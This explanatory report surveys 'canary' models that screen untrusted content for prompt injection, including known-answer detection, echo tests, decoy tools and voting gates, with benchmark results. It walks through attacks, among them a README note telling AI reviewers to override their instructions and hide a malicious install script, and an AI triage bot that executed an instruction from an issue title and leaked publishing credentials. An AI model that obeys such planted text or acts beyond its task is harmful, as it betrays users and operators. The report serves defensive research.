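# Canary agents: language models that read suspect content first, how they detect attacks and how they fail

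## What is a canary agent, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A canary agent, also called a sentinel, is a language model that reads suspect material before a more capable AI agent does. It has no working tools, so it cannot send an email, run a command or change a file. The system around it uses its behaviour, verdict or summary to decide how much of the material the capable agent may see. The suspect material is called **untrusted content** and consists of text or files whose author the system's operator does not control, such as web pages, emails, code changes and tool results. The name "canary" comes from the birds that coal miners took underground because bad air affected the birds before it affected people.

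Canary agents are easy to confuse with canary tokens. A canary token is a secret string that a defender plants in a prompt, file or database; if the string later turns up somewhere else, the defender knows that something leaked. The token itself does not read or judge content. Despite its name, *AgentCanary* (2026) is also unrelated to canary agents. It is a framework for testing how agents behave when, among other things, someone has put unsafe instructions into the emails, calendar entries or files they work on.

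### Instructions and data in one stream of text

A language model receives its operator's instructions, the user's request and the documents it has to work on as one sequence of tokens (word fragments), and predicts the next token from that sequence. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an input such as a web form, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's input separately so that the database engine never interprets the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent way to separate instructions from data, which is why David C thinks prompt injection may never go away in the way that SQL injection largely has.

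*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) measures how well models tell instructions from data. Each of its 9,160 test cases has a task, a text to perform it on, and a small extra request called a probe. In one case, the model has to classify the sentiment of a passage about a failed product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the probe. The researchers ran every case twice, once with the probe among the instructions and once with it inside the data. The separation score is based on the cases where the model answered the probe as an instruction, and it is the share of those where the model left the same probe unanswered as data. A model that kept instructions and data perfectly apart would score 100%. No model tested scored high, and better prompts and fine-tuning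 either helped little or made the models less useful.

Those results are for 2024 models, and there has been progress since. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changed the architecture by rotating the internal vectors that represent data tokens, so that the model receives data in a different form from instructions. This substantially increased separation and improved results on injection benchmarks, but it reduces the problem rather than removing it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) may explain why labels do so little. Models infer who is speaking from how a text sounds, and they tend to follow that cue even when the label contradicts it. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the model's internal confusion about the speaker was lowest and 70% when it was highest.

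Developers usually start by fencing, which means putting the untrusted text between markers, labeling it as data and telling the model not to obey anything inside. GitHub Next's *Canary*, a June 2026 post from GitHub's research group, recommends fencing as part of the baseline but objects that the fence is itself text in the same context window as the untrusted text. A long context can weaken the fence's effect, and a more specific or more recent passage can override it.

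### From a misled model to a harmful action

**Indirect prompt injection** exploits this weakness. An attacker plants instructions in untrusted content so that a model reading it follows them instead of its user's request. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve it. The applicant doesn't need access to the recruiter's system, because the recruiter feeds the CV to the model. In direct injection, the attacker writes the prompt.

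If a model only produces text, the worst an attacker can make it do is give a bad answer. If it has tools, the attacker may also be able to make it take actions. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2023), explains that developers teach the model a special syntax for requesting an action, such as a search of the user's email. An ordinary program scans the model's output for that syntax, performs the action and puts the result into the next prompt. Anyone who can steer what the model writes can therefore steer what the program does. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone with less authority tricks it into using its own authority for them. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call.

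OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes the same danger in terms of a source and a sink, both of which an attacker needs. The source is a way to influence the system, such as a web page the agent will read. The sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party.

Misleading a good model has become harder. The *Prompt injection* page in the documentation for OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own machines, cites a 2026 crowdsourced contest with 272,000 attacks across 41 agent scenarios. An attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. This happened in 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, both 2025 models. But the page also cites published success rates above 80% against leading defences once attackers adapt to them,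 and warns that smaller and older models remain much easier to steer. Even a 0.5% success rate may be too high for an agent that reads hundreds of strangers' emails a day.

Some attacks contain no instruction. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. Whether this is an attack depends on whether the claim is true. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differ in a single clause, with only one email in each pair claiming an authorisation or citing a policy. Two of Meta's injection classifiers, which saw only the emails, could barely tell the versions apart, scoring between 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect sorting. The classifiers needed to know what the user had authorised, and the emails did not contain that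 information. A canary that sees only the suspect content lacks it too.

### The running example: a package update

GitHub Next illustrates the problem with a software package update, which will be the example throughout. An agent must review the diff, the list of lines changed since the last release. The diff contains two changes.

The first is in the package's README, where the attacker has added a note addressed to automated review systems. In it, the attacker tells any assistant reading the diff to prioritize the note over its normal instructions, claims the change is safe, asks the assistant to leave the other change out of its report, and dictates a benign verdict.

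The other change is one line in package.json, the file that holds the package's settings. It makes a script run whenever someone installs the package, before that person has seen or approved anything the script does. Many legitimate packages also run a script on installation, so the line alone doesn't prove an attack. But a reviewer should investigate it, and the attacker wrote the README note to prevent that.

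Something close to this happened in early 2026 to Cline, an AI coding tool. According to GitHub Next, the compromised release matched the previous one byte for byte except for a single line in package.json, which installed a separate AI agent on developers' machines. The agent, OpenClaw, is not itself malicious, and a researcher at the security firm Endor Labs rated the overall impact as low. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats the grith.ai blog's account, which puts the number of downloads at about 4,000 in eight hours. In that account, an AI triage bot read and executed an instruction in the title of a GitHub issue, which gave the attacker the credential for publishing releases. The Hacker News (2026) was more cautious, reporting that the researcher Adnan Khan had discovered that an attacker could steal the repository's tokens this way, but that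 it was not yet clear who was behind the breach.

### What taking away the tools achieves

This report refers to three roles. The **main agent** is the capable model, with tools or private data. In the example, it reviews packages and may also be able to run code or approve a release. The **canary** reads the diff before the main agent does. The **checking agent** reads the canary's output and decides what follows from it. The main agent often does this itself.

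The canary cannot run tools, but some designs let it request them. In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026), a model reads the output of a tool, and the system blocks that output if the model responds by requesting another tool call, treating the request itself as a sign of an attack.

David C recommends a rule that came out of an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. A canary applies this rule literally. A stranger wrote the README and would not be given a command line, so the model that first reads the README does not get one either. Even if the note completely misleads the canary, it cannot run the install script or upload a password file. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes what can reach an agent from what the affected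 process can reach afterwards. Removing the canary's tools limits what it can reach, but the attacker's text still reaches it in full.

Even this protection depends on the surrounding software. Willison points out that a model without tools can still leak data if a program displays its output. The model can write an image link with private data in the address, and the data is sent out as soon as the program loads the image. So a canary should hold no private data, and nothing should turn its output into live links or images.

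The canary's report can still be false. A **compromised canary** is one whose output follows the attacker's text instead of its assigned task. It can describe the package update as harmless or as a change to the documentation, or copy the attacker's instructions into its report, where the checking agent will read them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) says that when a model has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger consequential actions, and the model's output should pose no downstream risk, such as manipulating another agent. Removing the canary's tools largely meets the first requirement but does nothing to make its output safe.

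### Gate and reader

Developers use canaries in two arrangements. In a **gate**, the main agent receives the original content if the canary detects no attack. In a **reader**, the main agent sees only the canary's report, never the original content.

GitHub Next's Canary is a gate in which small models without tools read the content and answer only "harmful" or "harmless", and a coordinating program counts their votes. If missing, malformed or contradictory votes leave no clear result, the gate blocks the content, which engineers call **failing closed**. A written policy defines harm for the task at hand. The README note counts as harmful under a policy against prompt injection, while a policy against malicious packages applies to the install script, regardless of what the README claims about it.

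OpenClaw's documentation advises operators to have a reader agent, either read-only or with no tools at all, summarise untrusted content and pass the summary to the main agent. Only the version without tools is a canary in the sense used here, since a read-only agent may still be able to open private files and put their contents in the summary. OpenClaw already gives each incoming Gmail message its own session, but this isolates only the conversation and leaves the agent's tools and permissions in place, so the documentation tells operators to route untrusted mail to a dedicated reader agent with its own restrictions. The handoff to the main agent also needs attention, because messaging between agents is on by default and an empty list of permitted pairs allows every pair.

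The two arrangements fail differently, as the package update shows. Suppose the README note fools the canary. Behind a gate, the main agent then receives the whole diff, including the note in the attacker's own wording. But the diff also includes the line in package.json, so the main agent may still notice the install script and object. Behind a reader, the main agent may never see the attacker's wording, but it gets only a summary that describes some documentation changes, and nothing else it has seen contradicts that. A canary that hasn't been fooled can do the same harm by accident if it summarizes a long diff and leaves out the malicious line.

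An attacker also has fewer options against a gate than against a reader. A canary in a gate passes on a single word, which the attacker can only try to flip, while a reader passes on a free-text summary that can carry a false story or a new instruction. But a false alarm at a gate blocks the entire item, while a reader can still deliver the useful part of a poisoned document. OpenAI reports that gate-like intermediaries, which sort inputs into malicious and regular, do not usually catch fully developed attacks. Detecting such an attack amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

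### From two models to the tools of 2026

The idea goes back to April 2023, when Willison proposed splitting an assistant into a privileged model with tools and a quarantined model without them. Only the quarantined model would read untrusted content, and he wrote that it should be "expected to have the potential to go rogue at any moment". The privileged model would never receive the quarantined model's free text, but it could receive a verified choice from a fixed set of categories. Willison was sceptical of using AI to detect attacks, and he called his proposal "pretty bad" because it would make assistants more complicated to build and worse to use. By 2025 Beurer-Kellner and colleagues had included it among six design patterns for agents.

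Neither of the 2026 tools fully follows Willison's proposal. GitHub Next keeps the canary's output as narrow as he wanted, but passes the original content to the main agent once the canaries have cleared it. OpenClaw's reader keeps the original content away from the main agent, but gives it a free-text summary, which Willison ruled out.

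## How can a canary's own misbehaviour reveal an attack?

Some developers detect attacks by checking whether the canary fails at a simple task. They ask it to do something any working model can do, such as repeating a word, and put the untrusted content in the same prompt. If the canary does something else, the content probably caused it. This test doesn't use the canary's own assessment of the content. GitHub Next's canaries vote on the content and OpenClaw's reader summarises it, so both tools depend on a model's account of text that may have misled it.

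Attackers exploit a model's tendency to obey planted instructions. This method uses the same tendency to detect attacks, because obeying them interferes with the canary's assigned task. The defender needs no list of known attacks. In the simplest versions, an ordinary program checks the result, so the attacker has no second model to manipulate.

### Known-answer detection

The best-studied version is **known-answer detection**, in which the canary's task has a correct answer that only the defender knows. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, credit the idea to a 2022 post by Yohei Nakajima. It works as follows:

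1. A program generates a random string, the secret key. Liu and colleagues used seven letters.
2. The program writes a detection instruction, which asks the model to repeat the key once and ignore the text that follows.
3. It adds the untrusted content after the instruction and sends both to the detection model, which is the canary.
4. It searches the model's output for the key. If the key is there, the content counts as clean. If not, the program flags it.

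Written as a rule, with k for the key, d for the detection instruction, x for the content and g for the detection model:

flag x if k ∉ g(d ‖ x)

The symbol ‖ joins the two texts, and g(d ‖ x) is the model's response to the combined text. The content counts as clean if the key appears anywhere in that response, even if the model adds a remark after it.

Liu and colleagues show one clean and one flagged case, both with the key DGDSGNH. The clean content is a sentence from a film review about two misfits who are magnificent together. The model printed the key, so the program passed the sentence. For the flagged case, the researchers added a request to classify the sentiment of a second, harsh review. The model wrote "negative", a sensible answer to the planted request, but left out the key, so the program flagged the content.

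The key must be random and secret because an attacker who knew it could try to make the model print it. Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows nearly everything else, including the detection model's parameters and the wording of the detection instruction. The rule also tends to fail closed, because the program flags the content whenever the key is missing, even if the model returns nothing or nonsense.

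In the package update, the program would ask the canary to repeat the key and ignore the diff. If the canary instead obeys the README note, writing the benign verdict and leaving out the key, the program flags the diff. The line in package.json doesn't trigger a flag this way because it contains no instruction to a language model. Known-answer detection only detects attempts to steer a model, so if the attacker left out the note, it would find nothing and the install script would still run.

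It can also flag harmless content. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their detector may react to benign instructions, such as a chatbot user's directions for handling pasted data. They suggest giving the detector more context, such as the chat history. READMEs are probably a hard case for the same reason, since they often tell people which commands to run.

### Training a model to be easier to mislead

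An off-the-shelf model sometimes fails to repeat the key after a harmless text, and sometimes repeats it even though the text contains an injection. The second mistake happens when the model resists the injection, which would be good behaviour in most other settings. Liu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a detection model, which they call DataSentinel, to follow injected instructions more readily while still repeating the key after clean text.

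They also wanted the detection model to catch an **adaptive attacker**, who knows the defence and designs the content with it in mind. So they framed its training as a game between the model and a simulated attacker. Mathematically, this is a minimax problem, in which the attacker chooses the worst case and the model minimises the damage.

In the game, the main model is f, its task instruction is t, and the output the attacker wants from it is e. Clean content is x and contaminated content is x′. The loss ℓ measures how far a model is from producing a given output, so ℓ(k, g(d ‖ x)) is small when the detection model is likely to print the key.

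The attacker's side is the inner problem. It consists of choosing x′ to maximise

−ℓ(k, g(d ‖ x′)) − α · ℓ(e, f(t ‖ x′))

The first term rewards the attacker when the detection model prints the key, meaning the attack goes unnoticed. The second rewards the attacker when the main model produces the output e, meaning the attack works. The number α sets the balance between them. Without the second term, the simulated attacker could win with a harmless text, which would pass detection anyway.

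The defender's side is the outer problem, which consists of adjusting g to minimise

−ℓ(k, g(d ‖ x′)) + β · ℓ(k, g(d ‖ x))

with each term averaged over many examples. Because of the minus sign, the first term rewards the detection model for failing to print the key after contaminated text. The second rewards it for printing the key after clean text, and β sets the balance. A model trained on the first term alone could do very well by never printing the key at all, and would then flag everything.

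Put together, the full objective is

min over g of [ average of max over x′ of ( −ℓ(k, g(d ‖ x′)) − α · ℓ(e, f(t ‖ x′)) ) + β · average of ℓ(k, g(d ‖ x)) ]

The term with f does not contain g, so the defender cannot adjust it. It only determines which attacks the detection model has to train against.

Nobody can solve this exactly, so Liu and colleagues work in rounds. In each round, a search algorithm improves the simulated attack against the current detection model, and then they update the model on the new contaminated examples and on clean ones. Three rounds were enough. The training data came from 500 summarisation tasks, and the process took about three hours on one graphics card, which they estimate cost $0.90 to rent. Unlike a real attacker, the simulated one knows the secret key. But it also has less freedom, because it can only optimise one short string that it has to reuse across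 all the tasks.

### How much the training helps

The evaluation covers seven target tasks, the jobs a user wanted done, such as spam detection, grammar correction and summarisation. Of the nine injected tasks, seven are the same kinds of job, one makes the application refuse to work, and one steals its instructions. Liu and colleagues used six open-weight models and nine existing attacks, six written by hand and three produced by optimisation, which gave 35,700 contaminated samples. They then added three adaptive attacks.

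They report two error rates. The **false positive rate** is the share of harmless items that a detector flags, and the **false negative rate** is the share of harmful items that it passes as clean. Each range below runs from the best task to the worst. For existing attacks, the table gives results for NeuralExec, the optimised attack that worked best in their experiments.

| Measure | Plain known-answer detection | DataSentinel |
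|---|---|---|
| Clean texts flagged | 1–10% | 0–1% |
| NeuralExec attacks missed | 0–21% | 0–1% |
| Adaptive, first hand-written attack: missed | 0–4% | 0% |
| Adaptive, second hand-written attack: missed | 0–35% | 0% |
| Adaptive, optimised, injected task differs from the user's: missed | 18–53% | 0–6% |
| Adaptive, optimised, injected task same as the user's: missed | 93% | 87% |

DataSentinel missed at most 7% of any existing attack, whatever the pairing of tasks. Its advantage over plain known-answer detection is largest for adaptive attacks, and the simulated attacker used in training seems to be the reason. Liu and colleagues also trained a version without the simulated attacker, using only simple, fixed injections. That version missed 98% of one hand-written adaptive attack when the user's task was grammar correction, while plain known-answer detection missed 15%. Training therefore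 has to make the model vulnerable to the attacks that someone would write after learning how the detector works.

The 87% in the last row comes from a case where the user wants the sentiment of a text and the attacker wants to change which sentiment the model reports. The attacker can do this without an instruction, by altering the text so that the model misjudges it. Nothing in the altered text tells a canary to stop repeating its key, so the canary's behaviour need not change. In package review, the user likewise wants a verdict on the update and the attacker wants to change it. An attacker could therefore write misleading documentation that contains no instruction and doesn't stop the canary from repeating its key.

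An attack that fails to hijack the canary can still harm the main agent. Liu and colleagues tested this by using the same injection-resistant model in both roles. When the model was trained with a method called StruQ, known-answer detection missed 99% of the adaptive attacks, and 5% of the missed attacks made the main model carry out the injected task. With another method, SecAlign, detection missed 95%, and 4% of those succeeded. The main model also got worse at the user's task, with its score falling from 0.65 to 0.45 with StruQ and from 0.70 to 0.50 with SecAlign. Whether a model follows an injection depends on the rest of the prompt, and the canary's instruction to "repeat this key" is very different from the user's task.

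In the same experiments, Liu and colleagues also asked Mistral-7B, the standard model they built DataSentinel from, whether a text contained injected instructions. It answered yes for 89% to 100% of the clean texts. When they used it for plain known-answer detection, it flagged at most 10% of them. Mistral-7B is a small model from 2023 and newer ones may judge much better, but for a model of that kind the behavioural test is clearly more useful.

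These results come from short texts, such as film reviews and text messages, and from models that are now old. Liu and colleagues also wrote the adaptive attacks against their own defence. In *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) have since found a structural vulnerability in known-answer detection and built an adaptive attack that exploits it. The low error rates above are therefore best read as results against particular attacks.

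### Echo tests and decoy tools

The open-source tool canary-scan uses the content itself instead of a secret key. The canary has to copy the text exactly, and a program compares the copy with the original. *I built a security tool by weaponizing AI stupidity*, a post in Elif's Newsletter written by an AI agent called Elif, explains that asking a large model whether content looks malicious is slow and expensive, and that the judging model is open to the same attack, while a program that compares two strings is not.

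An echo test checks far more of the canary's behaviour than a seven-letter key can. If an injection makes the canary add a sentence, drop one or answer a question, the copy no longer matches. The program normalises both texts, then compares them with no tolerance threshold, so harmless quirks can also set it off. Pkg Stats' *canary-scan* page, which reproduces the tool's README, lists these quirks. Some models open with a polite phrase, strip labels or rearrange the whitespace, and unusual Unicode characters cause trouble even for the default model. A calibration command runs 20 clean samples through a model to find its habits, which the user can then tell the program to ignore. The choice of model matters a great deal, because the three the developer tried copied between 30% and 95% of clean samples correctly.

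The test has a blind spot that known-answer detection lacks, because the correct answer is the attacker's own text rather than a secret. A canary that copies out an injection word for word therefore passes. That is the right result if the injection is too weak to affect anything, but a miss if the main agent would obey the same words. According to the README, a sophisticated injection can produce a matching copy and still carry a working payload. The newsletter adds that an attack aimed at a different model architecture could get through.

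A successful copy contains any injection in full, so no other model should read it. Instead of the copy, the tool returns a label, "clear" or "flagged", with some details about the scan. It withholds the text of flagged content, but for clear content it includes a preview of roughly the first 100 characters so that an operator can look for missed attacks. An agent that receives this preview reads some of the untrusted text.

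The canary also gets five decoy tools, which appear to let it run a command, read a file, send a request, send a message or update its memory. The prompt never mentions them, and the copying task doesn't require them. If the canary tries to call one, the program flags the content even if the copied text is perfect. A tool call is a stronger sign of an attack than a changed copy, because formatting habits don't explain an attempt to run a command. Still, some models call tools for no apparent reason when reading clean text, so the calibration counts those calls too.

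Decoy tools can't reveal an attack that only tries to change what the canary writes. The README note in the package update is meant to produce a false verdict, which a canary can write without calling any tool. The echo test might catch this attack, because a canary that writes a verdict has stopped copying the text. If the canary model doesn't support tool calls, only the echo test can be used.

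Two practical choices in canary-scan create further gaps. The program splits long content into overlapping pieces of 1,500 characters and shows each to the canary separately, so the canary may never see a whole instruction that is spread across a document. The tool also saves time by passing content from a list of trusted sources without scanning it, which lets through a compromised update from any source on the list. Cline's earlier releases were legitimate, and if a user had trusted the project's page because of them, the tool would have marked the bad release "clear" without testing it.

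Echo tests and decoys are a plausible way to catch attacks, but there is little evidence on how many they catch. The newsletter describes a trial in which the canary copied normal text perfectly, but stopped copying and called a decoy when the text contained an embedded command. The project's 50 automated tests use simulated model responses, so they check the program's logic and not whether real attacks work on real models. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, added decoy tools to an open-source detector called prompt-shield and wrote 20 tests for them, but left the decoys out of the experiments that measure its other detectors.

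### Any tool call as an alarm

CheckTool, the module from *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* that watches for tool calls, has measured results. Reading a tool's result, such as an email, should not by itself lead to an action, so the system only checks whether any tool call follows and needs no secret or copy.

After an alarm, the system can return an error to the agent or try to clean the content. To clean it, the system names the tool call and asks the model to remove the words that triggered it. Cleaning keeps the useful part of the content, but it relies on a model that the attack has just influenced.

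The researchers tested CheckTool on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, with three models and three kinds of attack. Under the strongest attack, injections succeeded in 22% to 30% of cases with no defence, depending on the model, and in about 2% with CheckTool. But CheckTool also reduced the share of tasks the models completed when there was no attack, from 62% to 54% for gpt-oss-120b, from 49% to 33% for Llama 3.1 70B, and from 84% to 42% for Qwen3-32B.

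According to the researchers, the losses come from false alarms, in which the model mistakes normal data for a trigger and removes information the agent needed. Models that reason more do this more often. For example, an ordinary email might ask for a reply, and a helpful model might start to write one. The size of the loss is less certain, because Qwen3-32B with CheckTool completed more of its tasks when attacks were present (57% to 58%) than when they were absent, and it is hard to see why an attack would help.

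The researchers also combined CheckTool with a module that extracts only the data the agent needs from a tool's output. This cut the attack success rate to 0.53% or less, even for the strongest attack, but the models then completed only 28% to 48% of their tasks without an attack.

CheckTool does not detect an attack that changes the details of an action the user already wanted. The researchers give the example of a user who asks an agent to pay a doctor. The agent looks up the doctor's email address in data where the attacker has planted a false one. The data contains no request for a tool call, so the check passes. The agent then makes the call the user requested, and the money goes to the attacker. The refund email that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe similarly supplies a false fact instead of an order.

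The defence MELON also looks at tool calls but doesn't use a separate canary. According to Munirathinam, it runs the main model twice and compares the calls from the two runs, which adds delay.

### Personas, repeated instructions and dropped refusals

The studio Hermes Labs released the open-source tool little-canary in February 2026. Its canary is Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer, and a check takes about a quarter of a second. In Hermes Labs' *Read the Behavior, Not the Input*, the developer Roli Bosch argues that the best attacks read like ordinary requests, so a defender should look at what a text does to a model. Little-canary gives the canary the raw input, rather than a task with one right answer, and checks its response for signs that the input has made it misbehave.

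The canary may be under attack if it adopts a persona from the input and speaks as that character, repeats a planted instruction as if it were its own, reveals instructions it was supposed to keep private, or drops a refusal it should have maintained. The package page for an older version, *Little Canary*, also lists phrases typical of a hijacked model and responses of unusual length. In March 2026, the security company Tenable announced a feature that monitors the production model in live traffic and treats a refusal, rather than a dropped one, as an early warning of a possible attack.

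Because there is no exact answer to compare with, little-canary has to recognise misbehaviour from the wording of the canary's response. According to the README on the package page, Hermes Labs' *Little Canary*, the default analyser searches the response for fixed text patterns. The canary runs at a setting that removes randomness from its output, so the results are repeatable. But the developers still had to anticipate how a misled model would phrase its response. Bosch's complaint that input scanners recognise only known phrasings therefore applies in part to this analyser. If the canary follows an injection in words that match no pattern, the analyser finds nothing. An experimental option has a second model judge the response, but that model would have to read text that the attacker may have shaped.

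Harmless text can cause a false alarm if it produces the same signs, as a novelist's request to speak as a character could. Hermes Labs found no false positives among 40 realistic chatbot prompts. This is encouraging, but the sample is so small that the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. Chatbot prompts also have little in common with software diffs or the contents of an inbox.

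A missing key can signal an attack even when the canary breaks down, but little-canary's signals need a working canary. If the canary model is unavailable, the tool passes every input through unscreened. The README describes this as a deliberate choice of availability over security and advises operators to monitor whether the canary is running. A reviewer of package updates would probably prefer a tool that fails closed, delaying updates until the canary is running again.

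### What little-canary's benchmark measures

The developer's benchmark consists of 208 adversarial prompts in twelve categories, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the production model. Opus alone refused 69.2% of them, leaving 64 without a refusal. With little-canary in front, refusals rose to 98.6%, leaving 3. Hermes Labs cautions that the figures depend on the production model, the canary and the mix of attacks, and according to the README there is no data from real deployments.

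It is hard to tell from this how much the canary itself contributes. The tool also has a filter that searches the input for known attack patterns before the canary reads it, which is the approach Bosch criticises. When a signal is too ambiguous to justify blocking, the tool can pass the input to the production model with a warning, and that model may then refuse it. On an older set of 160 prompts, the filter and canary together blocked only 37% without help from a production model. The README also reports 99.0% detection on 400 attacks from the TensorTrust collection, but again with Claude Opus as the production model. The test sets differ, so subtracting one figure from another would not measure the production model's contribution, but the results suggest that it is substantial.

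A refusal rate also doesn't measure how many attacks would have caused harm. Opus 4.6 did not refuse 64 of the prompts (30.8%), but that is not a rate of successful attacks, because a model can answer a hostile prompt without doing what the attacker wanted. The contest cited in OpenClaw's documentation counted only harmful actions that the agent carried out, and by that measure far fewer attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models and attacks were different. The benchmark's scores are also somewhat uncertain because Hermes Labs used a language model as a judge. *Your prompt injection defense metric might be lying to you*, a LessWrong post, warns that such judges can give noisy scores and may be open to gaming.

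The rate also doesn't measure whether the user's work got done. In the package update, a system that refuses to process the diff would score a success, although nobody has reviewed the update. *SecFid*, a project at the University of Illinois, treats this as a separate property called fidelity, which requires the model to resist the injection and still handle the text as part of its task. In one of its examples, a Spanish sentence is missing from a translation. This counts as a success under a security metric because the injection failed, but the user has received an incomplete translation.

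## How does a canary that votes on the content work?

A canary can also judge the content directly. The defender describes what counts as harmful, gives the canary the untrusted content and asks for a verdict. This can catch attacks that a secret key or a decoy tool would miss. In the package update, a model that looks for malicious code may object to the install script even if the attacker leaves out the README note and doesn't try to steer any model. But the defender then relies on the canary's verdict, which the attacker may try to influence through the content.

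### From policy to decision

GitHub Next's Canary consists of a harm policy, an optional pre-check, several detectors (the canaries) and a coordinator. The policy is a short structured record that defines harm, describes the input, lists warning signs for the pre-check, gives guidance for the detectors and specifies the two permitted answers, "harmful" and "harmless". A new policy changes what Canary looks for, but the code that collects and counts the verdicts stays the same.

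In the standard setup, an item goes through these steps:

1. The coordinator records the input and loads the policy.
2. If the operator has switched on the pre-check and it finds enough evidence of harm, the coordinator blocks the item without calling the detectors.
3. Otherwise, three language models without tools each read the input and answer "harmful" or "harmless".
4. The coordinator checks mechanically that each answer has the required form.
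5. If two detectors vote "harmful", the coordinator blocks the item. If two vote "harmless", the main agent receives it. In any other case, the coordinator blocks it.

Three valid votes always produce a majority, so the last rule only matters when a vote is missing or invalid. For example, one detector might vote "harmful", another "harmless", and the third return a paragraph of advice. Unlike little-canary, the gate then fails closed, so an outage would stop the work behind it. GitHub Next accepts this because a person can still review a blocked item, while an item wrongly let through reaches a much more capable system.

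The mechanical check catches only answers in the wrong form. If the README note gets a detector to return the single word "harmless", the vote passes the check and the coordinator counts it.

The pre-check can also do harm by raising a false alarm, because the detectors then never vote on the item. If it misses an attack, they still read the item. GitHub Next found that regular expressions (fixed text patterns) were brittle and flagged too much, and is experimenting with a small fine-tuned classifier instead. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran fifteen such classifiers on harmless tool results and found false positive rates from zero to over 90%. One of them, PIGuard, gave the maximum score to a message that said only that a password had been updated. It also flagged about 25% of harmless README excerpts, but only 6% after Liu removed the HTML tables, badges and links. Anyone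 adding a classifier to package review should therefore test it on real diffs first.

### The package update under two policies

Under a policy against prompt injection, the detectors look for attempts to steer the analysis. The README note is a clear case. An alarming subject isn't enough, so a README that merely discusses malware should pass, and so should the line in package.json.

Under a policy against malicious packages, the detectors check what the package does. The warning signs GitHub Next lists are running code during installation, accessing credentials, opening a shell, downloading further code and disguising code. The install script matches the first sign but is still hard to judge, because the new line only names the file to run. The detector can't ask to see that file, as a reviewer could, because it has to answer with one of two words.

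Neither policy covers what the other does. If the update didn't contain the note, the injection policy alone would give no grounds for blocking it. An operator who wants both protections would probably have to run the gate twice, at twice the cost. The detectors also read the note under both policies, so the attacker could influence the verdict even when the detectors are only supposed to assess the code.

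### The evaluation

GitHub Next tested the gate on 590 inputs, half of them harmful. The first dataset has 400 diffs of Python packages. The 200 harmful ones come from the monitoring company DataDog's published collection of malicious packages, and GitHub Next made the 200 harmless ones by comparing versions of ordinary packages from PyPI, the public index of Python software.

The other 190 inputs are conversations from the crowdsourced contest that OpenClaw's documentation cites. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest in full. Of these conversations, 95 contain an attack, and the other 95 are harmless controls that GitHub Next made by removing the injected text from the same conversations.

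| Setup | Harmful inputs missed | Harmless inputs flagged | Tokens used | Billing multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 3 (1.0%) | 0 | 18.79 million | 27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 mini | 4 (1.4%) | 0 | 31.27 million | 12.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5 mini | 4 (1.4%) | 3 (1.0%) | 29.89 million | 6.66 |

The last column adds up the rates that GitHub's Copilot service charged for each model in June 2026. By that measure, the better of the two cheap ensembles cost less than half as much as the premium model, even though three models read every input, which used 66% more tokens. The rates reflect billing policy, and GitHub Next warns against concluding that an ensemble is always cheaper.

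The one extra miss is very weak evidence about which setup is safer. With 295 harmful inputs, three misses are compatible with a true miss rate between about 0.2% and 3%, and four with a rate between about 0.4% and 3.4%. The results do show that three cheaper models can perform nearly as well as an expensive one on this material.

### What a fixed dataset leaves untested

The injection half of the test was probably easier than it looks. Contestants produced 8,648 successful attacks, but Dziemian and colleagues publicly released only 95. They chose attacks that had worked on Qwen, an open-weight model, and had not transferred to any closed model. Every detector in GitHub Next's table is a closed model, and one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, was in the contest. So the detectors had to recognise attacks that had already failed to hijack models like them. Recognising an attack is different from resisting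 it, but attacks that had worked on closed models would have been a harder test.

The contestants were also trying to make an agent take an action. None was trying to get a "harmless" verdict from a detector, as an adaptive attacker would. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks got past every detector it covers, even when a system combined several. A fixed dataset also gives each attack only one attempt, so it doesn't test attackers who learn from being blocked. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revised its attempts over hundreds of rounds in response to the defender's behaviour, and eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself.

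Good results on one dataset may not carry over to another either. Liu set each detector to flag 1% of harmless texts and compared how many injections they caught. PIGuard caught 95% on the BIPIA benchmark, which resembles its training data, but only 2% on AgentDojo. Liu also asked two general-purpose models for a yes-or-no verdict, which is closer to what Canary does. They caught 54% to 78% of the injections on two agent benchmarks but only 8% to 15% on BIPIA. Those two models are much smaller than GitHub Next's detectors, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for Canary.

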